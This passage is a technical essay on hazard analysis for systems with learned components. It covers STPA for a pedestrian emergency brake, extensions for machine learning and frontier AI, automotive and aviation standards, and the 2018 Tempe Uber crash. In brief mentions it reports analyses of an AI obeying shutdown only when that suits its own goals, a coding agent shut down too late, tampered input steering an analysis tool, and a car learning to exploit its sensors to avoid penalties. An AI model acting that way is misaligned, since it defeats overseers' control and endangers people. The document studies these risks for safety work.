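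- H-1: The car does not keep a safe distance from a pedestrian. [L-1]
- H-2: The car slows too sharply for the traffic behind it. [L-1, L-2]

H-2 is broader than ghost braking, because it includes braking for a real pedestrian. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h with a lorry ten metres behind at the same speed. The lorry's driver takes one second to react and then slows at 5 m/s². If the car brakes at 7 m/s², the lorry hits it at a relative speed of about 31 km/h. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², the lorry stops just under a metre short of it.

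Including the half-second delay, the gentler braking needs 31 metres to stop the car instead of 21. The brake can therefore avoid both collisions if it detects the pedestrian at 35 metres and has data about the lorry, but not if it detects the pedestrian at 21 metres.

The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. For example, the car must keep a safe distance from pedestrians, and it must not slow too sharply for the traffic behind. STPA does not determine which constraint should take priority when the car cannot satisfy both, but listing them together shows the engineers that they have to decide.

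### The control structure

In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers are at the top, the physical process is at the bottom, commands point down and feedback points up. Each controller has a control algorithm, which determines its commands, and a process model, which is its estimate of the current state of what it controls. Leveson and Thomas call a human controller's process model a mental model.

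The driver and the automatic emergency braking system both control the car's brakes, and the driver can override the system. Of the six functions in the data-flow diagram, Sense and Detect provide feedback, Track and Predict maintain the process model, Decide is the control algorithm, and Brake carries out the command. The analyst could add the regulator and the car maker above the driver; the car maker issues instructions and receives accident reports.

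To work out what feedback a controller needs, the analyst lists its responsibilities and asks what it must know to fulfil each of them.

| Responsibility of the automatic brake | What it must know | Feedback in the present design |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in time for a pedestrian | The pedestrian's position and the closing speed | Camera, radar, wheel rotation |
| Release the brakes when the way is clear | Whether the pedestrian has left the car's path | Camera, radar |
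| Give way to a driver who is taking action | What the driver is doing | Pedal and steering movements |
| Brake no harder than the traffic behind allows | The distance and speed of the vehicle behind | None |

The bottom row shows the missing flow that the balancing rule could not detect. Thomas makes the same criticism of functional decomposition in general. He gives the example of a list of an aircraft's functions that covers its trajectory, its energy and the environment on board but omits telling the crew what the aircraft is doing. An analyst who asks how each listed function might fail will not consider a failure to inform the crew.

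Thomas takes four conditions for effective control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of the system. The emergency brake has no way to observe the lorry, so it cannot reliably protect the traffic behind, even if all its parts work well.

The analyst found this gap only because someone had written down H-2. A team that forgot about following traffic at the start would draw a control structure with no row for it. STPA also involves much decomposition. Leveson and Thomas call the control structure a functional model, and they advise analysts to start with an abstract version and then add detail. They divide a system by authority and feedback, while structured analysis divides it by how data is transformed.

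### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The third step examines each command. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in some context because the controller fails to give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or keeps it up for the wrong duration. For commands that vary in strength, the analyst also considers too much and too little. For "brake", the results might include these:

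| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No command | The automatic brake does nothing when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver is not braking | H-1 |
| Command | It brakes when the way is clear and a vehicle is close behind | H-2 |
| Command (too strong) | It brakes at 7 m/s² when 4 m/s² would stop the car in time and a lorry is ten metres behind | H-2 |
| Wrong timing | It starts to brake when the pedestrian is already closer than the stopping distance | H-1 |
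| Wrong duration (too short) | It releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian | H-1 |
| Wrong duration (too long) | It holds the brakes after the pedestrian has gone and traffic is approaching from behind | H-2 |

Four of the six have a counterpart in the functional hazard assessment of the same brake. The other two are braking too hard and releasing too soon. A careful team could have found both with the older method, but STPA's checklist explicitly includes strength and duration.

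The context must describe the real situation, not what the controller believes about it. "It brakes when it wrongly detects a pedestrian" would mix the unsafe action with one of its causes and hide its other causes. The analyst also keeps an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as relatively easy to control, because the driver can still brake. Leveson and Thomas would assume that the driver might not brake, since STPA always considers the worst case.

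They describe the four types as provably complete. This applies to the ways in which a command can be wrong, but not to the contexts that make it dangerous, which analysts still have to identify.

### One complete loss scenario

In the last step, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. The controller may have failed physically, its algorithm may be wrong, another controller may have given it a bad command, or its process model may not match reality. If the process model is wrong, the analyst also has to explain why in the scenario.

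Take the case in which the brake releases too soon. Suppose Decide triggers braking whenever the time to collision is below 1.2 seconds and releases the brakes when it is longer. The camera is 1.2 metres above the road and two metres behind the bumper.

1. The car approaches at 50 km/h. A pedestrian is standing in the road next to a parked van, and the radar cannot separate the two echoes. Track therefore estimates the distance from the camera image, using the point where the pedestrian's feet meet the road.
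2. The time to collision drops below 1.2 seconds. The brakes take hold 0.15 seconds later and slow the car at 7 m/s².
3. After another fifth of a second, the car is 12 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 45 km/h, so the true time to collision is 0.96 seconds. But the nose of the car has dipped by one degree. The feet now appear higher in the image, as they would if the pedestrian were further away, and Track estimates 15.5 metres.
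4. From this, Predict calculates a time to collision of 1.24 seconds, and Decide releases the brakes.
5. The nose rises, the estimate corrects itself and the car brakes again. If the brakes were off for three-tenths of a second, the car hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h.

Detect drew its box in the right place and every other function followed its rule, but a feedback loop through the car's suspension made the process model wrong by 3.5 metres. Examining interactions in pairs would not have revealed the problem either, because the collision requires all three of the dipping nose, the lost radar echo and the release rule.

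Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case in an aircraft's brakes. During anti-skid braking, the measured wheel speed can momentarily fall to zero, so the automatic controller registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake.

The scenario leads to new requirements. Track should correct its estimates for the car's tilt, and Decide should keep braking until the car has stopped or the pedestrian is clearly out of the car's path. Continuing to brake would also help if Detect missed the pedestrian in a few images.

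Analysts also look for scenarios where the controller gives the right command but the car does not carry it out, perhaps because of a broken wire or a slow pump.

STPA directs the analyst to ask why the feedback might be wrong while the car is braking, but the analyst has to know that cars dip when they brake. The control structure would not show this link, because it usually omits purely physical relationships, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge. A HAZOP team could reach the same scenario by applying "more" to the distance that Track sends to Predict. Only trials can show whether an STPA team or a HAZOP team is more likely to find it.

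### Adding the training process and the network's layers

In this brake, the learned component supplies feedback. In other designs it is the controller, and the important mistakes may have been made during development, long before anyone drove the car. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two of the papers analysed the development process as well as the system in operation, and none looked inside the learned component.

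The survey's first author, Yi Qi, also led the work on HILLS. The group made a similar extension to STPA, called DeepSTPA, which adds two sets of control loops. One covers data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers as controllers. The other follows data through the layers of the network.

Their example is an emergency brake that uses reinforcement learning, which means that a program tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards for good results. For each action, its network estimates a Q-value, the total future reward it can expect, and the program usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary STPA can identify the unsafe action in which this component fails to send the correct braking signal. Qi and colleagues trace it further back:

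- A developer writes an incomplete reward function.
- A developer chooses wrong training settings.
- A layer that scans the input does so too coarsely and loses information.
- The highest estimated Q-value differs from the true one.

Including the reward function helps the analyst find hazards that originate in development. If the developers penalised hitting pedestrians but forgot about the traffic behind the car, the program could learn to brake hard at the slightest uncertainty. An analyst who studied only the finished car might blame the sensors. If the control structure includes the developers, the analyst can ask what feedback would have revealed the omission before the car went on sale.

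The layer-by-layer analysis is less convincing. An inaccurate Q-value is a cause, not a command given in a particular context, and Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing the two. To deal with inaccurate Q-values, Qi and colleagues recommend varying the training data, balancing exploration against known good actions, replaying past experience and adding intermediate rewards. This is standard advice for training any such program, so a team could arrive at it without a hazard analysis.

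The group compared DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA of an emergency brake. They judged that DeepSTPA identified hazards "comprehensively" instead of "partially", but required high instead of low effort. They did not count hazards or use independent analysts. The comparison shows that DeepSTPA covers more stages of development, but not how many more real hazards a team would find for the extra work. *RL-STPA* (2026) also reinterprets the steps of STPA for control policies learned through reinforcement learning.

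### A sepsis alarm, an insulin pump and an image generator

STPA needed much less change in a study of three systems outside the car industry. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) drew three boundaries for each system, covering stages of development and use, and made nine control diagrams in all.

The first system, from the Netherlands, uses linear regression to predict sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it. The losses include a baby's death, wasted time, and damage to the doctor's reputation or the patient's privacy. One unsafe action can occur long before any baby is at risk, when the team that processes the data chooses clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The program would then partly learn to reproduce that suspicion, although it is meant to predict sepsis before doctors suspect it.

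In another scenario, a doctor on the ward who does not understand the reason for an alarm orders the wrong test. Rismani and colleagues also found that the diagram depends on hospital policy. A doctor who can ignore the alarm controls the system, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the system constrains the doctor.

The second system, under development in Canada, uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, without a human approving each dose. The learned program and the pump are themselves controllers. One unsafe action, the pump not releasing enough insulin at the right time, is a familiar kind of malfunction. The analysts also counted loss of comfort and autonomy, which an analysis limited to physical injury would leave out.

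For the third, they studied text-to-image tools, which artists use to make storyboards for videos. They interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. The losses were of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. Developers could set a safety filter's threshold badly and let harmful prompts or images through. One possible cause was that the analyst responsible for safety requirements had no time to review the dataset before the launch. Another was that a model's developers often have no feedback loop with the people who created its data.

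Rismani and colleagues sorted the unsafe actions into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication. A data-flow diagram of the finished product would be of little help in finding failures of communication, because it doesn't show teams or deadlines. The researchers turned their procedure into a guideline called PHASE, which four graduate students tested in draft.

One of their observations implies a limit on what any such analysis can do with a learned component. In STPA, analysts draw the system boundary around what designers can control. Developers control the architecture and the training data, but not what the network learns from them, which they sometimes do not understand. The analyst can therefore draw control loops around the network with some confidence, but not inside it.

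The study shows that STPA's concepts can describe very different systems, but not that they improve on a good analysis by another method, because the researchers did not carry one out for comparison. Rismani and colleagues also point out that a diagram of commands and feedback cannot fully represent people who make decisions together.

### Language models as assistants

All this takes time and expertise, which most software teams lack. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried to reduce the need for both by using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to support an STPA. They analysed a chatbot that recommends hiking trails.

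They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, from hikers to local businesses, and 145 possible losses. With the model's help, they derived 1,159 hazards from these in a few minutes for less than two dollars. They then used the model to merge similar hazards, with a human supervising the level of detail, which left 50. Some were useful and not obvious, such as the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

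Others were not hazards in Leveson and Thomas's sense. One, that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", describes a missing solution. The list of fifty was also at least five times as long as the handbook recommends, and the team designed controls for only three of the entries. A language model removes most of the work of producing a list, but someone still has to decide which entries matter.

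The later steps were more productive. The team had designed a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, but when they analysed the control actions, they found that nothing ensured an operator would look at it regularly. They added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false alarms and a monthly check with the operator. Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model and produce a superficial analysis.

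An analysis tool of this kind can create its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of such a tool, in which the controllers include the language model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed before errors are resolved.

### Frontier AI

Since 2025, several groups have applied STPA to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA could identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. This is a modest result, since any systematic checklist might do the same, but he noted that the companies did not describe a structured method of hazard analysis in any detail.

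The handbook's prompts for loss scenarios are general, such as a delayed sensor signal or a flawed algorithm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) goes through the control loop piece by piece and provides prompts specific to AI. One is that the AI processes information much faster than its human controller. Another, for the shutdown command, is that the AI has its own goals and obeys only when doing so does not interfere with them.

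An engineer analysing a brake pump would never need that last prompt, but it still fits the method, because Leveson and Thomas insist that an arrow in a control structure does not imply that the recipient will obey. Barrett and colleagues limited their prompts to the operation of a simple arrangement in which humans control a process that contains an AI. They left out groups of AI agents, AI controllers and systems that modify their own training.

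Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a generic company that uses an AI agent to write code for its own systems. In their control structure, a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent all control the company's code. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts the agent down too late. This can happen without any component failing. The team may have recognised the danger in time but needed too long to get approval, or the warning may have reached them late.

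The researchers used standard STPA and two related methods, STECA and FRAM. STECA is a way to search the description of a planned system for missing controllers and feedback. With it, they found that published safety frameworks name someone who may expand the use of a model but no one who may restrict it. FRAM is a way to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident. It needed adjustment because it assumes that technology behaves much more consistently than an AI agent does.

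Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents and used a language model to propose and group candidate loss scenarios. They expect other analysts with the same sources to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which make an analyst's judgements open to inspection but do not remove them. A company that wanted a fuller list of hazards could have two teams work separately and compare results.

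## The case for treating a learned component as one indivisible unit

Rismani and colleagues could draw control loops around a learned component but not inside it, because developers do not choose what it learns. Some engineers adopt this limit as a rule. They divide a car into functions in the usual way, but they do not subdivide a function that a neural network performs. They specify and test that function from outside and add other components to catch its mistakes.

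### Structure that comes from training

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, give the reasons for treating a learned component in a car as one unit. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, expects software to be a hierarchy of components with defined interactions. Human assessors can then understand a complex system piece by piece, and engineers can use formal methods that combine results about the pieces. Both work much less well if the pieces change with every software update.

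The parts inside a trained network might change when it is retrained. Engineers choose the network's layers and connections, but Salay and colleagues regard these as a generic mechanism for running whatever the training produces. Suppose researchers examine the learned component Detect and find one group of units that responds to legs and another that responds to heads. No engineer specified either group, and retraining on slightly different images can change the arrangement arbitrarily. Even the same images can produce a different network, because training settles on one of many good solutions, and two networks that behave alike can differ greatly inside. An analyst who had assessed the leg group might have to start again after the next update.

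The argument depends heavily on the claim that a network's internal structure can change when it is retrained. Salay and colleagues did not measure how much it changes, which is a question for interpretability research. A car maker can freeze a network after training, and an analyst could study that version and repeat the work after each retraining, which would be expensive but possible. So the argument gives a good reason not to reuse an analysis of a network's internal structure after retraining, but a weaker reason never to attempt one.

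The argument also leaves open how big an indivisible unit may be. Salay and colleagues applied it to networks that do the whole job of driving, then extended it to components that are too complex. ISO 26262 calls for limiting the size of components and giving each a coherent purpose, but it's hard to judge a learned component's complexity when nobody can read how it works.

### No complete specification for "pedestrian"

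Salay and colleagues took another argument from a 2012 conference paper by Spanfelner and others. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify each component completely, so that they can verify each step of the design against the one before. A set of training images cannot replace that specification because it contains only its own examples, whereas a rule such as "brake when the time to collision is below 1.2 seconds" covers infinitely many cases, including ones nobody thought of. Training doesn't count as verification either, because it fits the network to those same examples.

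More images would not fully solve the problem, since "pedestrian" may have no complete specification. Evidence from psychology suggests that rules only partly capture such categories and that people also need examples. It is unclear, for instance, whether someone pushing a bicycle, someone on a scooter, or a child sitting in a cardboard box is a pedestrian. Engineers can decide individual cases, but they can't list them all in advance. Salay and colleagues therefore want to relax the standard's requirement for complete specifications for functions that have to perceive the world.

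Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how many of the methods in ISO 26262 still apply to a learned component, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. If engineers have a specification but cannot interpret the component, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods, which include inspections and walkthroughs. If they can interpret the component but have no specification, about half of each still apply. Detect has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, so it would presumably do worse. The figures still explain the appeal of treating the component as one unit, because a team that can write even a partial specification can use many of the testing methods without examining the network's internals.

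The National Academies describe how engineers might write data requirements for learned components. For each scenario and each component, designers state how much training data they need and how it must vary. They plot accuracy against the amount of data and extend the curve to estimate how much data a given accuracy would require. The target accuracy depends partly on how hard it would be to handle the remaining errors elsewhere in the design. A separate team then writes its own data requirements for testing.

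Even a separate team may collect test images that share an accidental pattern with the training images, such as snow behind the bears. The National Academies therefore want components to show which parts of an image led to a prediction. This requires a little information about how the unit works internally, although testers can also look for such shortcuts from outside by changing the backgrounds.

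### One failure mode, seen from outside

Salay and colleagues are more optimistic about failure analysis. A learned component can have faults that ordinary programs don't, such as a poor network layout or bad training data, but they argue that these faults only make the component wrong more often. It has one failure mode, an incorrect output for some input. Most software fails that way too, so methods such as FMEA still apply.

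This is largely right for tracing effects. To work out what the brake will do next, an analyst needs to know whether Detect missed a pedestrian, invented one or misplaced a box, but not why the error happened. Each kind of error has different effects. There are also many possible causes. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, cite a catalogue of 1,470 separate hazards that could affect computer vision.

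Correlated errors are a bigger problem. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Its network has stopped learning, so it always gives the same output for the same input. It does not fail at random like a worn connector. The randomness lies in which inputs arrive, so Pai defines the failure probability as:

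P(failure) = Σ p(x), summed over every input x for which the output is wrong

Here p(x) is the probability of meeting input x. Successive images of one pedestrian are often very similar inputs, so Detect's misses tend to come in runs.

Suppose two versions of Detect both miss pedestrians in 7% of images. The first misses them at random. The second finds 93% of pedestrians every time and never finds the other 7%, perhaps because they wear dark coats. Over ten images, which take one second, the chance of missing a given pedestrian every time is about three in a trillion for the first version and 7% for the second. An FMEA entry that read "wrong output, 7%" would not distinguish between them.

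Engineers can reduce this problem by moving the unit's boundary. Pai's unit contains both the network and the step that confirms a sign once the network has detected it in enough of 12 images. An earlier design put that step in the braking controller. With the step inside the unit, testers can count missed signs instead of missed images, so a run of misses counts as one failure.

The safety assessment allows about two missed signs in 10,000. To support that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no misses. In Pai's example, the assessment also rates the loss of the warning as minor. A brake that protects pedestrians would need a much stricter limit and far more tests.

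Other components can also change the error rate by changing p(x). For example, if the car maker raises the brake's top speed, Detect will probably miss more of the small, distant pedestrians it now has to find, even though Detect itself hasn't changed. A component that acts on the world can also influence its own inputs. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that learns from rewards and is penalised for driving too close to others. It might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is.

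Some hazards involve no wrong output. For example, drivers who overestimate an assistance system may stop paying attention. Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 to widen its definition of a hazard to include such cases. FMEA on a learned component can trace the effects of a given error, but the analyst also needs to know which errors occur together and what the rest of the car was doing.

### Limiting the effects of errors

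The National Academies find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. Engineers who accept this finding and choose not to analyze the network's internals have to limit the harm its errors can cause.

One way to check a learned component is to state something that must be true of every correct output. Salay and colleagues suggest requiring that a pedestrian be less than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall. In a SMIRK image, a figure of that height 21 metres from the car would be about 106 pixels high, so Track could discard any taller box at that distance. The rule would remove a giant face on a billboard, but not a life-sized poster at a bus stop, and it would not recover a pedestrian whom Detect had missed. A rule about time might help with missed pedestrians, since a person standing in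 the road in one image can't be gone a tenth of a second later.

Another option is to run two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Suppose each misses 7% of pedestrians and falsely reports one in 1 of every 1,000 images, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either reports a pedestrian, it misses 0.5% of pedestrians, but false reports double. If it brakes only when both do, false reports fall to one in a million images, but it misses 13.5% of pedestrians. In practice the errors won't be independent. If neither training set contains people with umbrellas, for example, both recognisers may miss the same person.

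Runtime monitors check whether the component is in a situation it can handle. The National Academies recommend a novelty detector for each learned component, and another detector for when the system leaves its design conditions. For example, a system meant for motorways in daylight and good weather has to recognise fog. If it uses a learned component to do so, that component will also make errors. Novelty detectors are also hard to test, because once engineers have collected novel examples, they will usually want to train on them. Estimates of a detector's error rate assume that these known novelties resemble future ones, an assumption nobody can check before deployment.

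Components can also output confidence scores. If Detect's scores are well calibrated, 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a pedestrian. The National Academies want systems to use these scores to act cautiously when confidence is low, for instance by slowing down for an unidentified object 100 metres ahead until the camera has a clearer view. An emergency brake has less time for this, but it could warn the driver at a lower score than it requires for braking.

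A safety envelope restricts the actions themselves. Engineers define a set of behaviours known to be safe, and the learned component may choose only among those. For the emergency brake, they might limit deceleration to 4 m/s² unless the radar also detects an obstacle. With the lorry ten metres behind, that limit is just low enough to avoid a crash. But either braking or failing to brake can be dangerous, so the envelope has to depend on what is in front of the car and behind it, and it needs its own reliable sensing to do so.

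In a few cases, engineers can correct every known error. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) studies simplified versions of ACAS X, a planned system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. ACAS X takes its instructions from a table that lists advice for each situation. Even a heavily reduced horizontal table exceeds two gigabytes, but current flight computers have about half a gigabyte of memory.

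The researchers trained a network to imitate the table, compared the two at every point, and stored the network's mistakes in a second, much smaller table. The system checks this second table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the points. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

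This is the most successful use of the indivisible-unit approach, because it works with any network, however poor, as long as there is room to store its mistakes. But it guarantees correct advice only at the points in the table, not between them. It also needs a complete table of correct answers, which doesn't exist for detecting pedestrians.

### When the unit is the whole driver

With end-to-end learning, the unit includes almost the whole system. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia trained a network to steer a car directly from raw sensor data, with no separate components for finding the lane or planning a path. Tesla and Wayve have since built driving software around end-to-end networks.

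An end-to-end version of the emergency brake would turn images and the car's speed directly into a brake command. It would have no interface between Track and Predict, so two programmers could not disagree about where a distance is measured from. But engineers could no longer divide the half-second delay among functions or give Detect its own accuracy requirement. After a crash, they would struggle to tell whether the network had failed to register the pedestrian or had misjudged the distance.

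Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning, because it conflicts with the standard's assumption of a stable hierarchy. They also cited a theoretical result that, in some cases, end-to-end learning needs exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. Radlak and colleagues left end-to-end learning out of their proposal for fitting machine learning into ISO 26262.

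A safety envelope could still veto a dangerous command, but it would need the pedestrian's position, which the end-to-end network doesn't output. Engineers would have to build a separate sensor, detector and predictor for the envelope. The safety system would then contain the functions they had removed from the driving system, and much of the hazard analysis would shift to it.

Another possibility is to design divisions into the network from the start. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose a separate branch for each kind of sensor, all feeding one shared internal representation. If the camera fails, the laser scanner's branch should keep the car going. The design is still a concept without test results, and the researchers leave verifying that the branches are independent to future work. Their suggested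 implementation makes independence doubtful, because it converts the laser data into an image, merges it with the camera's image and passes both through the same network.

### Standards in late 2026

In aviation, SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives the plainest official statement of the position. It treats a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models plus the data processing they need, as "a single entity for assurance purposes". Engineers still have to carry out a functional hazard assessment of the aircraft and its systems, working from the top down, but at the constituent's boundary they switch to a separate process for data, training and testing.

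The standard's first edition will cover only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and will exclude the two most demanding of aviation's five assurance levels. Christensen and colleagues' network would probably be outside its scope, since they say wrong collision-avoidance advice could be catastrophic. SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

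In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) gave a similar reason for needing new rules, which is that engineers may not be able to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level. The agency published its first proposed rules in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

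EASA released a draft of its latest technical guidance in June 2026, extending it to reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. Researchers are working out how to apply the agency's framework. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) uses a functional decomposition of the whole system to derive the conditions in which the learned component must work.

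In December 2024, ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in cars. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by systematic errors, hardware faults and "output insufficiencies" of AI elements. An AI element can be a trained model or a whole AI system, so the term doesn't settle where the boundary should be. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. In October, it registered projects for two parts of a full international standard, one on definitions and concepts and the other on general requirements, leaving room for later parts on specific methods such as machine learning.

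Radlak and colleagues object to treating machine learning as a matter for individual software units. They want engineers to consider it before setting the boundary, starting when they define the vehicle function and its hazards. For the emergency brake, that would mean asking whether a camera and a network can detect a child at 21 metres in the rain before promising that the car will stop.

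## How components that each meet their requirements cause harm together

Once engineers have drawn a boundary around a learned component, testers can check it thoroughly, but they learn less about the assumptions that components and people outside the boundary rely on. When those assumptions are wrong, they can create an emergent hazard. In a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, several such assumptions failed within six seconds.

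### Lost history: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

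The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. "Other" objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

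The table shows how the software processed data about the woman. The last column is calculated from the recorded speeds and distances, assuming that the brakes engage immediately.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Deceleration needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
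| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | 2.8 to 3.8 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 4.1 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 m/s² |

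A program needs at least two positions to work out which way an object is moving, and each time this one changed its classification of the woman walking across the road, it was left with only one. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along a lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and that plan no longer worked.

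The sensors worked, and the system reported no faults during the trip. The classifier was wrong, but the NTSB cites no accuracy requirement that it violated, and developers expect an unfinished system to misclassify objects. The prediction software followed its own rule, but that rule was safe only if labels rarely changed, which the classifier did not guarantee. A contract between the two components would have had to limit how often a label could change, as well as how often it could be wrong.

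The assigned goal seems to have mattered as much as the discarded position history. The record shows no change of class between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had up to a second of history for a "bicycle" and still predicted that it would follow the lane.

Even a correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it had to rely on their observed movement to predict that they would cross, and it could do this only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Uber's designers had not provided for jaywalking, although the company trained its operators to expect it. Testing each component against its requirements could not have exposed this gap, because no requirement covered jaywalking.

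Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The new version also contained other changes, so the simulation does not show how much the retained history contributed.

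The emergency brake could have the same weakness. Suppose Detect starts to label cyclists separately, and Track restarts its confirmation of an object whenever the label changes. Track needs two further images to confirm an object, so each change delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. If Detect first finds someone 30 metres ahead and the car needs 21 metres to stop, three label changes use up 8.4 of the 9 metres to spare.

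### One second without braking

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that called for deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration of more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

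After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from the woman. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

All this followed the design. Uber had made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency, but the software gave no signal when it began to suppress braking. She would have had to notice the danger herself during the one second that the software suppressed braking.

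The delay probably did less harm than the late recognition that came before it. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full deceleration. Even if it had started braking without the delay, it would have hit the woman at roughly 50 km/h, or about 35 km/h under the looser limit that Uber adopted later. But ordinary braking would have stopped the car if it had begun 3.9 seconds before impact.

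The operator in the Tempe crash broke a requirement, so the crash is not a pure case of parts that all meet their requirements. Uber prohibited operators from using phones, but she was streaming a video on hers. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

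Her inattention was still partly a result of her working conditions. The NTSB cites consistent research showing that people monitor automation very poorly, and get worse at it as failures become rarer. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the camera that faced her. The emergency design depended on an alert operator, but Uber's staffing and supervision decisions made it less likely that she would be alert.

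### Two braking systems in one car

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two sets of radars operated on the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

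Each system could have passed its own tests, because both problems appeared only when the two systems ran in the same car. Switching off the Volvo system solved the conflict, but Uber's system did not replace all of its functions. For example, Uber's system would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

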